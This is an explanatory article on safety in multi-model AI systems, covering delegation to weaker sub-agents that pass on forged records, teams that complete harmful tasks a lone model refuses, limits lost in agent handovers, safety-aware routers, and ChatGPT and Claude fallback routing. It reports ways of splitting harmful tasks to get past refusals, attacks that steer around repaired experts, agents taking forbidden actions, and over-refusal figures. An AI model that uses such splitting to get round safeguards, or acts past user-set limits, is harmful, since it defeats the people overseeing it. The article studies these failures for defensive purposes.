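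A weaker reader made no difference in several conditions. When the forgery had no flaws to notice, the lead model accepted it nearly every time, whichever model read it. Codex never accepted a false claim because it was repeated in several files, in either arrangement, and explicit instructions hidden in a file failed everywhere. Delegation therefore adds errors only where the lead model would have caught the forgery and the reader doesn't. Wang and Mannby emphasize that lead models made two errors in 1,080 cases when they read the files themselves, but this total excludes the forgeries that also deceived them, such as the combined set in Codex.

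The results suggest that the reader's weakness is the main cause, though Wang and Mannby are cautious about this conclusion. How information arrives also matters. They gave models the same false report, and the models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a sub-agent's result but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a fellow agent. The sub-agent's instructions may matter too, because the lead model writes them, and the researchers could hold them constant only in their own program.

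When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue line all 180 times. Claude Code's records show that Haiku mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports to the lead model. The lead model made 54 errors in the 84 cases where the report left out the warning. It also made 21 errors in the 96 cases where the report included it, so it was partly at fault. With the archivist's note, however, leaving out the warning made no clear difference to the error rate.

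Another possibility is that delegating makes the lead model check less. In Claude Code, it took an average of 6.3 steps with tools when it read the combined set itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby call this a hypothesis because they didn't run a test that forced or prevented a check. The hypothesis would fit their finding that the attack didn't work in a code repository, where checking a claim takes one quick search.

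The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. The system's error rate falls between those of its two models, often close to the weaker one's. With the combined forgeries, the system made 75 errors and Haiku alone made 136, so the lead model corrected or avoided many of Haiku's errors. The system erred about as often on facts that Haiku got wrong on its own (42%) as on those Haiku got right (41%), so it wasn't simply repeating Haiku's mistakes. Repeated measurements of the same fact also disagreed 13% of the time.

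The setup also forced delegation. Wang and Mannby took away the lead model's file tools in Claude Code, so it couldn't open a suspicious record as it could in ordinary use. In a smaller test with 15 errors in 40 cases, telling the lead model to read the record itself removed all the errors. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record left three errors, and warning that the files might be unreliable left one.

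False information is harder to stop once a model has passed it on in a report. In a simulated chain, a misled model wrote its conclusion for a second model that did not have the source record. Five models tested in the second role, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also had the source record, they made no errors in 780 cases.

### Harm that no single model sees whole

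Dividing a task can also hide its purpose. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a person could misuse models that were each safe on their own by dividing a task among them. They argued that testing models one at a time is therefore inadequate. In their experiments, the person chose how to divide the task, but an agent system may divide it automatically.

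In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to a model working alone and to teams made up of copies of the same model. They compared 13 arrangements on browser, desktop and programming tasks. In some teams, a lead model divided the work among agents that each had only some of the tools, such as clicking or filling in forms. The researchers call these agents "specialists", although the agents had no specialist training.

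The table gives the share of 100 harmful browser tasks that each model or team completed.

| Model | Alone | Lead model and two agents with different tools | Highest of all team arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% |

Every agent in the GPT-4o team had the same weights, so a prediction based on either the average or the weakest member would be a harm rate of 10%. The team's actual rate was 38%. GPT-4o refused 75% of the tasks at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 40% when it led the team. The other agents saw single steps, such as opening a page or filling in a form, which gave them little reason to refuse. Hagag and colleagues suggest that no agent in such a team judges the task as a whole.

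The effect depended on how the agents worked together, and no arrangement was safest on every kind of task. When four GPT-4o agents worked as equals and each could see the full goal, they completed 7% of the harmful browser tasks. A lead model with a single helper completed 5%, half the rate of GPT-4o alone, although the difference was only five tasks and could be chance. In programming, GPT-4o completed fewer harmful tasks alone (9.4%) than as a group of equals (20.6%) or in a chain where agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in turn (42.5%).

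The GPT-4o teams with divided tools completed 95 to 98% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. An operator who compared the designs only on harmless tasks would therefore have picked one of the riskier ones.

The better-aligned models mostly stayed safe. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and almost none of the harmful programming tasks. Desktop tasks were an exception. There were only 44 harmful ones, and GPT-5.4 completed five (11.4%) alone and seven (15.9%) with a single helper. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a model with strong safety training can recognize a harmful purpose from part of a task.

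*Position* (2026), which opposes certifying models one by one, holds that safety depends on how models interact and not on their size or alignment. Hagag and colleagues' results support the view that interaction matters, but they contradict the rest of the claim, because the choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of arrangement. In the same two-agent design, the harm rate ranged from 1% with GPT-5.4 to 42% with Llama 70B.

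### What a handover can lose

A model that hands over work often passes on a summary instead of the full record, and the summary can leave out a limit the user set. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this by shortening the record an agent works from. No model broke the user's limits when it had the full record or a shortened version that kept the limits. Violations became common only when the shortened version omitted the limits. In one comparison, restoring them cut the violation rate from 62% to 0%.

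A limit can also survive in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested agents that passed on instructions with conditions, such as a required approval. When they passed on the original state directly, every condition survived and the next agent took no forbidden actions. After several rounds of summarizing, 97.2% of the conditions no longer worked as conditions, and the next agent took a forbidden action 31.9% of the time. In some cases, a missing authorization had become an optional check. Another way of rewriting the handover disabled fewer conditions (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8% of the time). The harm therefore depends on how the receiving agent handles an unclear instruction, as well as on how many conditions are lost.

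*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes the general problem. Each exchange between agents can be valid by itself, while the whole process becomes unsafe because a later agent has lost the record of where the information came from, what it was for or who authorized it.

Passing on the full record avoids this loss, but the next model then inherits the previous one's mistakes. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a stronger model take over programming tasks that a weaker one had begun. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60.7% of the tasks alone, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79.2%. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full record, it solved 69.2%, closing less than half of the gap between them. When it received Haiku's code changes without the record, it solved 72.4%. Removing the record helped much more with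 a pair of GPT models.

Routers that switch models in the middle of a conversation create a similar situation. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early replies and a second model write the last. On an instruction-following test, the switch changed the second model's success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. A strong model's earlier replies often helped a weaker one, apparently by setting a format for it to follow. When answering questions about a text, the second model sometimes stuck to earlier answers instead of going back to the text.

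Ganz et al. and Khraishi et al. measured quality, not harm, but their results are a reason to doubt harm rates based only on fresh conversations. A general model that refuses a request at the start of a conversation might continue an answer that a less careful model began, or it might refuse to go on. An operator can find out which only by testing the model on conversations that another model started.

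### Changing the route without repairing the models

An operator can lower the average harm rate by making the specialists safer or by sending them fewer harmful requests. In the example with the 40/40/20 split, repairing the specialists so that their harm rates fall to 2% and 3% lowers the system's rate from 16.4% to 1.8%. Changing only the split, to 97/2/1, also gives 1.8%. But a person who reaches the weakest model faces a harm rate of 3% in the repaired system and 40% in the rerouted one.

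Research on mixture-of-experts models offers an analogy, although their experts are parts of one network, not separate models. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, ordinary safety training that could change all its weights. On three types of jailbreak, its share of harmless answers rose from between 10% and 47% to at least 99%.

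The researchers then reran the trained model but forced it to use the same experts as before training while it read each request. The share of harmless answers fell to between 54% and 61%, so part of the improvement had come from avoiding unsafe experts that the training had not repaired. The share was still higher than before training, so the training must have repaired some of the unsafe experts.

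The RASA method first finds the experts that are unusually active during successful jailbreaks and trains only those, keeping the routing fixed. It then trains the gate to route a disguised request the same way as the plain version. With the original routing restored, the RASA model still gave harmless answers 94 to 96% of the time. An attack designed to steer around the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% against the model with ordinary safety training.

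An operator of a multi-model system can run a simpler version of this check, because each model also works by itself. If the specialists do badly when tested directly but the system does well, the system's safety depends on the router. This may be acceptable when the router is reliable and nobody else can reach the specialists. But then a routine change, such as a new price or a retrained subject classifier, could raise the harm rate even if the models stay the same.

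### Which figure describes a system

The average harm rate is a good measure of harms that add up over many ordinary users. If a health assistant with a harm rate of 16.4% receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month, each from a different person, it will give about 164 harmful answers. Lowering the average will protect some of those people.

For a harm that one person could cause with one good answer, such as a nerve agent attack, the average harm rate is a poor measure of the risk. That person has good reason to keep trying, so the relevant figure is at least the weakest model's harm rate, and may be closer to the chance that at least one model gives a harmful answer when every model is tried. Adding safe models doesn't reduce this risk, so the operator has to remove the weakest model, repair it, or block the request before any model receives it.

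Neither figure is reliable once models share a task. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing the system with a version whose models don't interact. If the failure is just as common in that version, it comes from one of the models, as when a router sends a request to an unsafe specialist. If the failure is rarer, the interaction was making it more common, as when Claude Opus 5 went from one error to 75 after a weaker model began reading for it. If the failure disappears, the interaction created it, and no test of the separate models could have found it.

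## Routers that score safety as well as usefulness

A perfect router would send every harmful request to a model that handles it safely. Most real routers predict a single quality score for each model, which works only if every query calls for the same kind of answer. A question about sorting a list in Python calls for a correct and useful answer, but a request for an untraceable poison usually calls for a refusal.

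*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 12 open models, with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, on usefulness and safety, which it calls utility and security. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco built for security work, came first on security and ninth on utility. Qwen3.5-27B came fourth on utility and ninth on security. A router that scores only utility would tend to choose Qwen3.5-27B, even for requests where most of the other models are safer.

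The best length limit for answers also differs between utility and security. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, utility rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the limit grew to about 4,000 tokens. Security peaked at a limit of 120 tokens, where utility was 40.5%. A sentence or two is enough for a refusal, but a mathematical solution is of little use if the limit cuts it off halfway.

According to Bhatti and Vaddina, earlier work on safety routing, such as SafeRoute, mostly dealt with choosing which safety classifier checks a request rather than which model answers it.

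### How SCRouter combines two scores

Zhang and colleagues built SCRouter, a router that predicts utility and security separately, then decides how much weight to give the two for each query. It chooses both a model and one of 12 length limits, so a pool of 12 models gives it 144 options.

SCRouter first estimates how likely the query is to be security-sensitive. A small language model turns the query into an embedding, and a probe turns the embedding into a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on queries labeled 0 for ordinary or 1 for security-sensitive.

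Next, SCRouter estimates the chance that each model would finish its answer within each length limit. It uses that chance to predict quality:

predicted quality = (chance of finishing × quality if finished) + (chance of not finishing × quality if cut off)

It does this calculation once for utility and once for security, because a cut-off affects them differently. Half a solution to an equation is rarely useful, but half a reply to a harmful request is often still safe. SCRouter then mixes the two predictions and subtracts a penalty for cost:

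combined quality = (1 − w) × utility + w × security

score = (1 − μ) × combined quality − μ × cost

The operator sets μ (mu), which works like λ in the ordinary scoring rule. Cost is measured as a fraction of the highest cost in the training data. SCRouter scores all 144 options without running any of the models, then runs only the highest-scoring option.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed, and the pool has a capable model and a careful one, each with a single length limit. SCRouter predicts a 90% chance that the capable model will finish, with a utility of 0.95 if it does and 0.45 if it doesn't. The capable model's predicted utility is therefore (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.45) = 0.90. The table gives made-up values for the other predictions, with w at 0.7 and μ at 0.2.

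| Model | Utility | Security | Cost | Combined quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.3 × 0.90) + (0.7 × 0.50) = 0.62 | (0.8 × 0.62) − (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.436 |
| Careful | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.10 | (0.3 × 0.55) + (0.7 × 0.95) = 0.83 | (0.8 × 0.83) − (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.644 |

The careful model wins, but if the probe had given the same query a weight of 0.1, the capable model would have won by 0.628 to 0.452. The choice changes at a weight of 0.375, so the probe largely determines which model answers a query like this one.

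The weight estimates whether a query is security-sensitive, not how much damage a bad answer could do, so a question that might draw a stereotyped reply can get the same weight as a request for a nerve agent. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for safer and cheaper AI systems, argues that a safety-aware router should consider how severe a failure would be. It also argues that the system should be able to escalate to a stronger model after the first one has answered, since a cheap option can look adequate at the start and fail later, for example when sources conflict. SCRouter does neither, though an operator could partly make up for this by raising w on the most dangerous subjects. Setting w to 1 makes security the only standard and doesn't require retraining.

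### SCRouter's results on mixed queries

To test SCRouter, Zhang and colleagues built SCRouterBench, a set of 38,869 queries, about half of them ordinary and half security-sensitive. They ran every query under all 144 options. They trained routers on 70% of the queries, used 10% for tuning and tested on the remaining 20%. A further 2,753 queries came from nine sources not used in training.

The measure is how much of the gap between random choice (0%) and the oracle (100%) a router closes, averaged over a range of costs. SCRouter-L and SCRouter-M differ in the size of the model that computes the embedding, which has about 600 million parameters in SCRouter-L and about 23 million in SCRouter-M.

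| Router | All queries | Utility | Security | All queries, unseen sources | Security, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter-L | 60.9% | 52.9% | 72.0% | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| SCRouter-M | 60.5% | 52.9% | 70.9% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| R2-Router | 48.0% | 49.4% | 39.1% | 15.6% | 0.3% |
| CARROT-KNN | 42.1% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 23.7% | 1.2% |
| RADAR (linear) | 39.2% | 44.9% | 27.4% | 27.7% | 19.9% |

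R2-Router, the best competing router on familiar sources, chooses among the same 144 options but predicts a single quality score. SCRouter-L beat it by 3.5 points on utility and 32.9 on security, so most of the improvement came from security queries. The improvement seems to come mainly from keeping the two predictions separate. Merging SCRouter-L's two predictors into one lowered its overall score from 60.9% to 49.9%, close to R2-Router's. Giving every query the same weight w lowered the score less, by 6.9 points.

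On security queries from unseen sources, R2-Router did about as well as random choice, and several other rivals did worse. SCRouter still did much better than its rivals, but it also did worse than it had on familiar sources, mainly because its probe recognized 74.2% of security queries from unseen sources, compared with 99.6% from familiar ones. SCRouter therefore treats about a quarter of unfamiliar security queries as ordinary and chooses a model for them mainly on usefulness.

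A high security score also doesn't guarantee a low harm rate. Only 5,500 of the 18,987 security queries (29%) are harmful requests or requests that pose a cybersecurity risk. Others test for toxic language, stereotypes or leaks of personal data. Nearly 4,000 are questions with a right answer, such as whether an act is wrong or which income group a person belongs to. Foundation-Sec-8B ranks first on the average over all of these queries, so it may not be the model most likely to refuse a request for a poison.

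The tests cover single queries only, not conversations. Zhang and colleagues describe SCRouter as "a cost-aware routing layer, not a safety guarantee".

### How much a router adds to a well-chosen single model

Bhatti and Vaddina tested whether a router can produce fewer harmful answers than using the safest model for every request. They took 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced at Stanford.

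Their router has a small predictor for each model that estimates, from the words of a request, how likely the model is to answer harmfully. The router picks the model with the lowest estimate. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the particular request affects the choice. At 1, the router uses only its predictions for that request, while at 0 it uses only each model's average predicted risk, so the same model answers every request. The researchers tuned this setting on the training requests.

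They compared the router with a single model chosen in two ways. The fair way was to choose the model with the lowest harm rate on the training requests, as an operator would have to do. The other was to choose the model with the lowest harm rate on the test requests, which makes the same error of using hindsight that affects comparisons of accuracy. To imitate distribution shift, they left whole categories of harm out of the training data and tested on those categories. The table gives the average harm rates.

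| Models in the pool | Single model, chosen in hindsight | Single model, chosen fairly | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With all 44 models, the hindsight figure is zero because in every test at least one model gave no harmful answers to the held-out requests. An operator couldn't have known in advance which model that would be.

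The router looks worse than a single model chosen in hindsight, but slightly better than one chosen fairly. Hindsight distorts the comparison more when the test requests differ from the training ones. In a separate run, choosing in hindsight lowered the single model's harm rate by 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points when whole categories were held out, but by only 0.3 to 3.0 points when the researchers split the requests at random. With random splits, the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average.

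Under shift, the router beat the fairly chosen model by only 0.7 to 3.1 points on average, and the median advantage was zero. In pools of two to five models, the router sent every held-out request to that same model in 82 to 91% of cases. In the full pool, it did so in three of the five tests. When it used a different model, it nearly always used that one for every request. Almost all of the router's advantage came from choosing one model slightly better, not from matching requests to models.

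The predictions were too weak to support more than that. A useful predictor should assign a higher risk to a request the model answers harmfully than to one it answers safely. The router's predictors ranked such pairs correctly 86% of the time with random splits but only 65% of the time when the categories were new, and guessing would give 50%. In simulations, a router that relied entirely on such predictions needed to rank about 79% of pairs correctly to beat a fairly chosen model in a pool of two, and 68% in the full pool. Replacing the word-based method with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters raised the result on new categories from 65% to 69%, just above the 68% needed in the full pool.

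The large errors from hindsight may be specific to this dataset. Bhatti and Vaddina checked seven sets of safety results with pools of two models, and the effect was large only on these HELM requests. On AIR-Bench, which has 87 models and 5,694 requests, hindsight made a difference of 0.5 points under shift, while the researchers had predicted at least 2. A hundred of the 393 HELM requests concern copyright, and without them the extra error from shift falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. The error also depends on the AI judge. With all 44 models, it is 11.3 points if an answer counts as harmful when either of two judges marks it harmful, but 1.2 points under the GPT judge alone. Under that judge, the router has no advantage in the full pool.

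Routers may help AI agents even less. Bhatti and Vaddina looked at AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents encounter hostile instructions in the material they read. A perfect router that picked a model before the task began would have lowered the harm rate by at most two points, partly because the safest model failed on only 0.2% of tasks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

SCRouter's results look much better than Bhatti and Vaddina's, but the two studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compare SCRouter with random choice and seven other routers, but not with the best single model. A single good model can also do far better than random choice.

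Bhatti and Vaddina report harm rates for random choice and for the oracle, so their results can be converted to Zhang and colleagues' scale. The next table shows the converted results for the version of their router that relies entirely on the request, again with whole categories held out. The single model in the table is the one with the lowest harm rate across all 393 requests. It was chosen with those results already known, which gives it some advantage.

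| Models in the pool | Random choice | Router | Best single model | Oracle | Gap recovered by the router | Gap recovered by the single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.2% | 22.4% | 21.6% | 15.7% | 62% | 66% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 15.5% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 58% | 74% |
| 44 | 33.6% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 75% | 90% |

A router can therefore recover 62% of the gap and still give more harmful answers than one fixed model. The figures aren't directly comparable with SCRouter's 60.9%, which also reflects usefulness and averages over different costs. But a score of this kind can't establish that a router is better than a well-chosen single model.

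There is still good reason to think SCRouter would beat any single model. Bhatti and Vaddina's requests were all harmful, so the best single model was simply the safest, and the router could gain only by finding requests on which that model failed. SCRouterBench also contains ordinary queries, and the models that do best on those often aren't the best on security, so any single model has to be a compromise. A router only has to tell the two kinds of query apart to be able to send each kind to a model that suits it.

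The pools also differ. In the HELM pool, the safest model had a harm rate of 3.3%, compared with an average of about 34%, so a router had little room to improve on it. Zhang and colleagues used 12 open models, none of which was best for most queries.

Bhatti and Vaddina's predictors and SCRouter's probe both became much less accurate on unfamiliar requests. SCRouter's unseen sources may have been the easier test, because they cover the same nine kinds of security problem as the training data. Another SCRouter test left out each of the 15 training sources in turn, which for security queries meant leaving out a whole kind of problem. SCRouter recovered 50.5 to 54.9% of the gap on average, depending on the version, compared with 34.7% for the best rival, but those averages include the ordinary sources as well as the security ones.

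To settle the question, researchers could compare SCRouter with two simpler policies. One would use the same model and length limit for every query. The other would use SCRouter's probe to sort queries into ordinary and security-sensitive, then send each group to its own fixed model. The researchers would choose these models using only the training queries, then test all three policies on kinds of harm that were absent from training. They would compare the policies at equal cost, use more than one judge, and report usefulness and harm separately. SCRouterBench already records the result of every query under all 144 options, so most of this would need no new answers from the models.

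If SCRouter beat the single model but not the two-model policy, its benefit would come from recognizing risky queries. An operator could then get the same benefit by using a safety classifier to send those queries to a safer model, which is roughly what ChatGPT and Claude do with some flagged requests. If SCRouter beat both, choosing among many models for each query would be worthwhile. The two-model policy might well perform almost as well as SCRouter, because routing by type of task accounts for much of the gain in accuracy comparisons.

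### Over-refusal as a cost of safety routing

A router that selects only for low harm will favor models that refuse a lot. In the pool of 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate and ranked only 37th for avoiding over-refusal. Bhatti and Vaddina measured over-refusal with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

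According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to reject more toxic prompts can also cause over-refusal, where the model rejects harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones.

Newer models suggest that this trade-off can be avoided. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for several models as of November 2025. The 393 harmful requests above come from HarmBench. Higher scores are better on both tests.

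| Model | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

GPT-5 was by far the safest of these on HarmBench and did as well as Grok-4 on XSTest. But XSTest scores combine harmless and unsafe prompts, so a cautious model and a permissive one can get the same score for opposite reasons. The test may also have become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, an entry covering 81 models, marks the test as saturated, which usually means that scores are too high to separate the best models.

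The choice of judge affects over-refusal rankings even more than harm rankings. Bhatti and Vaddina compared two AI judges on the same replies. The judges' top-five lists had three models in common for low harm but only one for avoiding over-refusal. The rank of 37th is therefore quite uncertain.

A model that refuses too often can also be an unreliable safety checker. Kaiyom and colleagues tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-scoring model in the first version of HELM Safety, to judge other models' replies. It produced usable grades for only 72.8% of the replies in one especially harmful set, largely because it refused. GPT-4o graded them all. An operator who assigns the safest model in a pool to check the others' answers could run into the same problem.

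SCRouterBench doesn't measure how much over-refusal SCRouter causes, because it has no set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probe's error rates give some idea of how many people could be affected. On unseen sources, it mistook 13.3% of ordinary queries for security queries. If an assistant received 100,000 queries, 100 of them harmful, then at these rates the probe would catch about 74 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 13,300 harmless ones.

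Most of those 13,300 users would probably still get an answer. But SCRouter would choose the model and the length limit mainly for security, so the answer might come from a less capable model or stop after 120 tokens. People whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as a pest controller asking about poisons, are the most likely to be refused.

As with harmful requests, an operator has to measure separately where the router sends harmless requests that sound dangerous. Suppose a capable model refuses 2% of these requests and a careful model refuses 10%. If the router sends 13% of all harmless traffic to the careful model, the operator might expect an over-refusal rate of (0.87 × 2%) + (0.13 × 10%), or about 3%. But if the router sends 80% of the dangerous-sounding requests to the careful model, their real over-refusal rate is (0.20 × 2%) + (0.80 × 10%), or 8.4%.

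## Switching a flagged request to another model in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT and Claude have used a simpler design than SCRouter. One model answers by default, and another takes over only when a safety classifier flags the conversation. The classifier estimates how likely the text is to involve a certain risk, such as suicidal intent or a request for malware, and flags the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold the company has set.

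ChatGPT moved sensitive conversations to a model that OpenAI considered more careful, whereas Claude Fable passes high-risk requests to a model that Anthropic considers less capable.

Switching to a stronger model and switching to a weaker one suit different risks. A clumsy reply or a flat refusal could harm a person who mentions suicide, so a stronger model may be best. When someone wants to break into a computer network, a more skilled model's answer is more dangerous, so a weaker model is safer. A company that wants to cover both risks needs to identify which one a request poses, because sending all flagged requests to the same model could make one of the two problems worse.

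### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those where it detected acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It had trained them to reason about its safety rules before answering.

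By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on September 28. It now applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", not only acute distress. ChatGPT decided whether to switch for each message separately, and the switch was temporary. The new model could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

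Paying subscribers were furious that ChatGPT moved them off the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that the model could change mid-conversation without the user noticing. The Decoder reported that critics found the system patronizing and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

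Users also complained about false alarms. One user published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a collection of rerouted messages. In one message, the user asked the chatbot to distinguish itself from "Nexus", a persona it had been playing, and ChatGPT sent the message to a model labeled gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reported that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to this model too, and that a second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to receive messages that might be asking for something illegal.

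These examples are good evidence that false alarms happened, but not of how common they were, because users chose which messages to publish. The explanations of why the router flagged each message are guesses. The complaint that users weren't told about the switch is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how often the router was wrong. Someone who got an unexpectedly cold reply to a personal message couldn't know that a different model had written it unless they asked.

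### Whether people in distress got better answers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that answers falling short of the company's standards had become 65 to 80% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. This figure doesn't measure the effect of routing, because OpenAI credits most of the improvement to an October 3 update of ChatGPT's default model, made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. It lists rerouting among several other changes, along with reminders to take breaks and better access to crisis hotlines.

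The closest thing to a measurement of the switch is a comparison with GPT-4o, the model many of the complaints were about. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations. The table also gives automated scores for the default version of GPT-5 before and after the October update.

| Subject | Reduction in undesired answers, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o | August GPT-5, answers meeting OpenAI's standard | October GPT-5, answers meeting OpenAI's standard |
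|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

When ChatGPT moved a person in distress from GPT-4o to the October model, they were therefore probably less likely to get a bad answer. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The comparison also covers only what happens after a switch. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of people in distress the classifier missed, or the number of other people it moved unnecessarily.

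The automated scores also need caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the tests were built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, which would have lowered the August scores. Even so, the two versions, both called GPT-5, differed by 65 points on severe symptoms, so a router that sent people to the default model would have protected them much less in September than in October. Routing in September may still have helped, since OpenAI had found that GPT-5 at launch gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

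It's unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for emotional messages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, doesn't mention the switch. It reports that Astra itself answers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, and refuses fewer harmless requests. For some conversations about self-harm or violence, OpenAI has added "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. It has also replaced ChatGPT's default models since 2025, most recently GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026, so the results in the table don't describe the models people use now.

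If the default model handles distress well, a missed switch does much less damage. This is a good reason to improve the default model even if the router stays.

### The launch of Claude Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, in June 2026. It released Fable to the public with classifiers that stop it from answering on certain subjects. It gave Mythos, which lacks some of these limits, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure.

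The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and Claude notified the user. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and expected them to flag harmless requests. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, harmless or not. Across all subjects, the classifiers flagged requests in less than 5% of sessions on average.

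That average hides large differences between users. An accountant might never see a switch, while a biologist would have been using Opus 4.8 for most of the working day. Anthropic also didn't say how many of the switched sessions were harmless, so the average isn't a false-alarm rate.

Anthropic also reported that with the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. In that test, the system blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result is good evidence that the classifiers withheld Fable's hacking skills in tests where nobody tried to evade them, but it doesn't measure how much help a person would get from the whole product, in which Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with the fallback on.

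### The rules now in force

Anthropic has since changed where some requests go, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Kind of request | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design, molecular design | Opus 5 answers |
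| Development of the most advanced language models | Infrastructure for distributed training, design of AI chips | Opus 5 answers |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Attempts to expose its summarized thinking | Claude blocks the request and no other model answers |

"Dual-use" knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The classifiers catch a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. The rule on language-model development covers only a narrow set of tasks.

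Flagged cybersecurity requests go to an older model than biology requests because the fallback models have limits of their own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has classifiers for offensive cybersecurity and itself falls back to Opus 4.8. In biology, Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable at the long research tasks that worry it most, so Opus 5 answers under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5.5 is better at biology and falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use questions. Anthropic therefore chooses a fallback by how capable it is in the field, and the newest model isn't always suitable.

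If Opus 4.8 blocks the request too, the user gets no answer. People with legitimate work in these fields can apply to verification programs that loosen the limits on some models.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results, files, material from connected services and its memory of earlier conversations. A lawyer who asks Claude to summarize a folder of evidence could trigger a switch if one document is a toxicology report.

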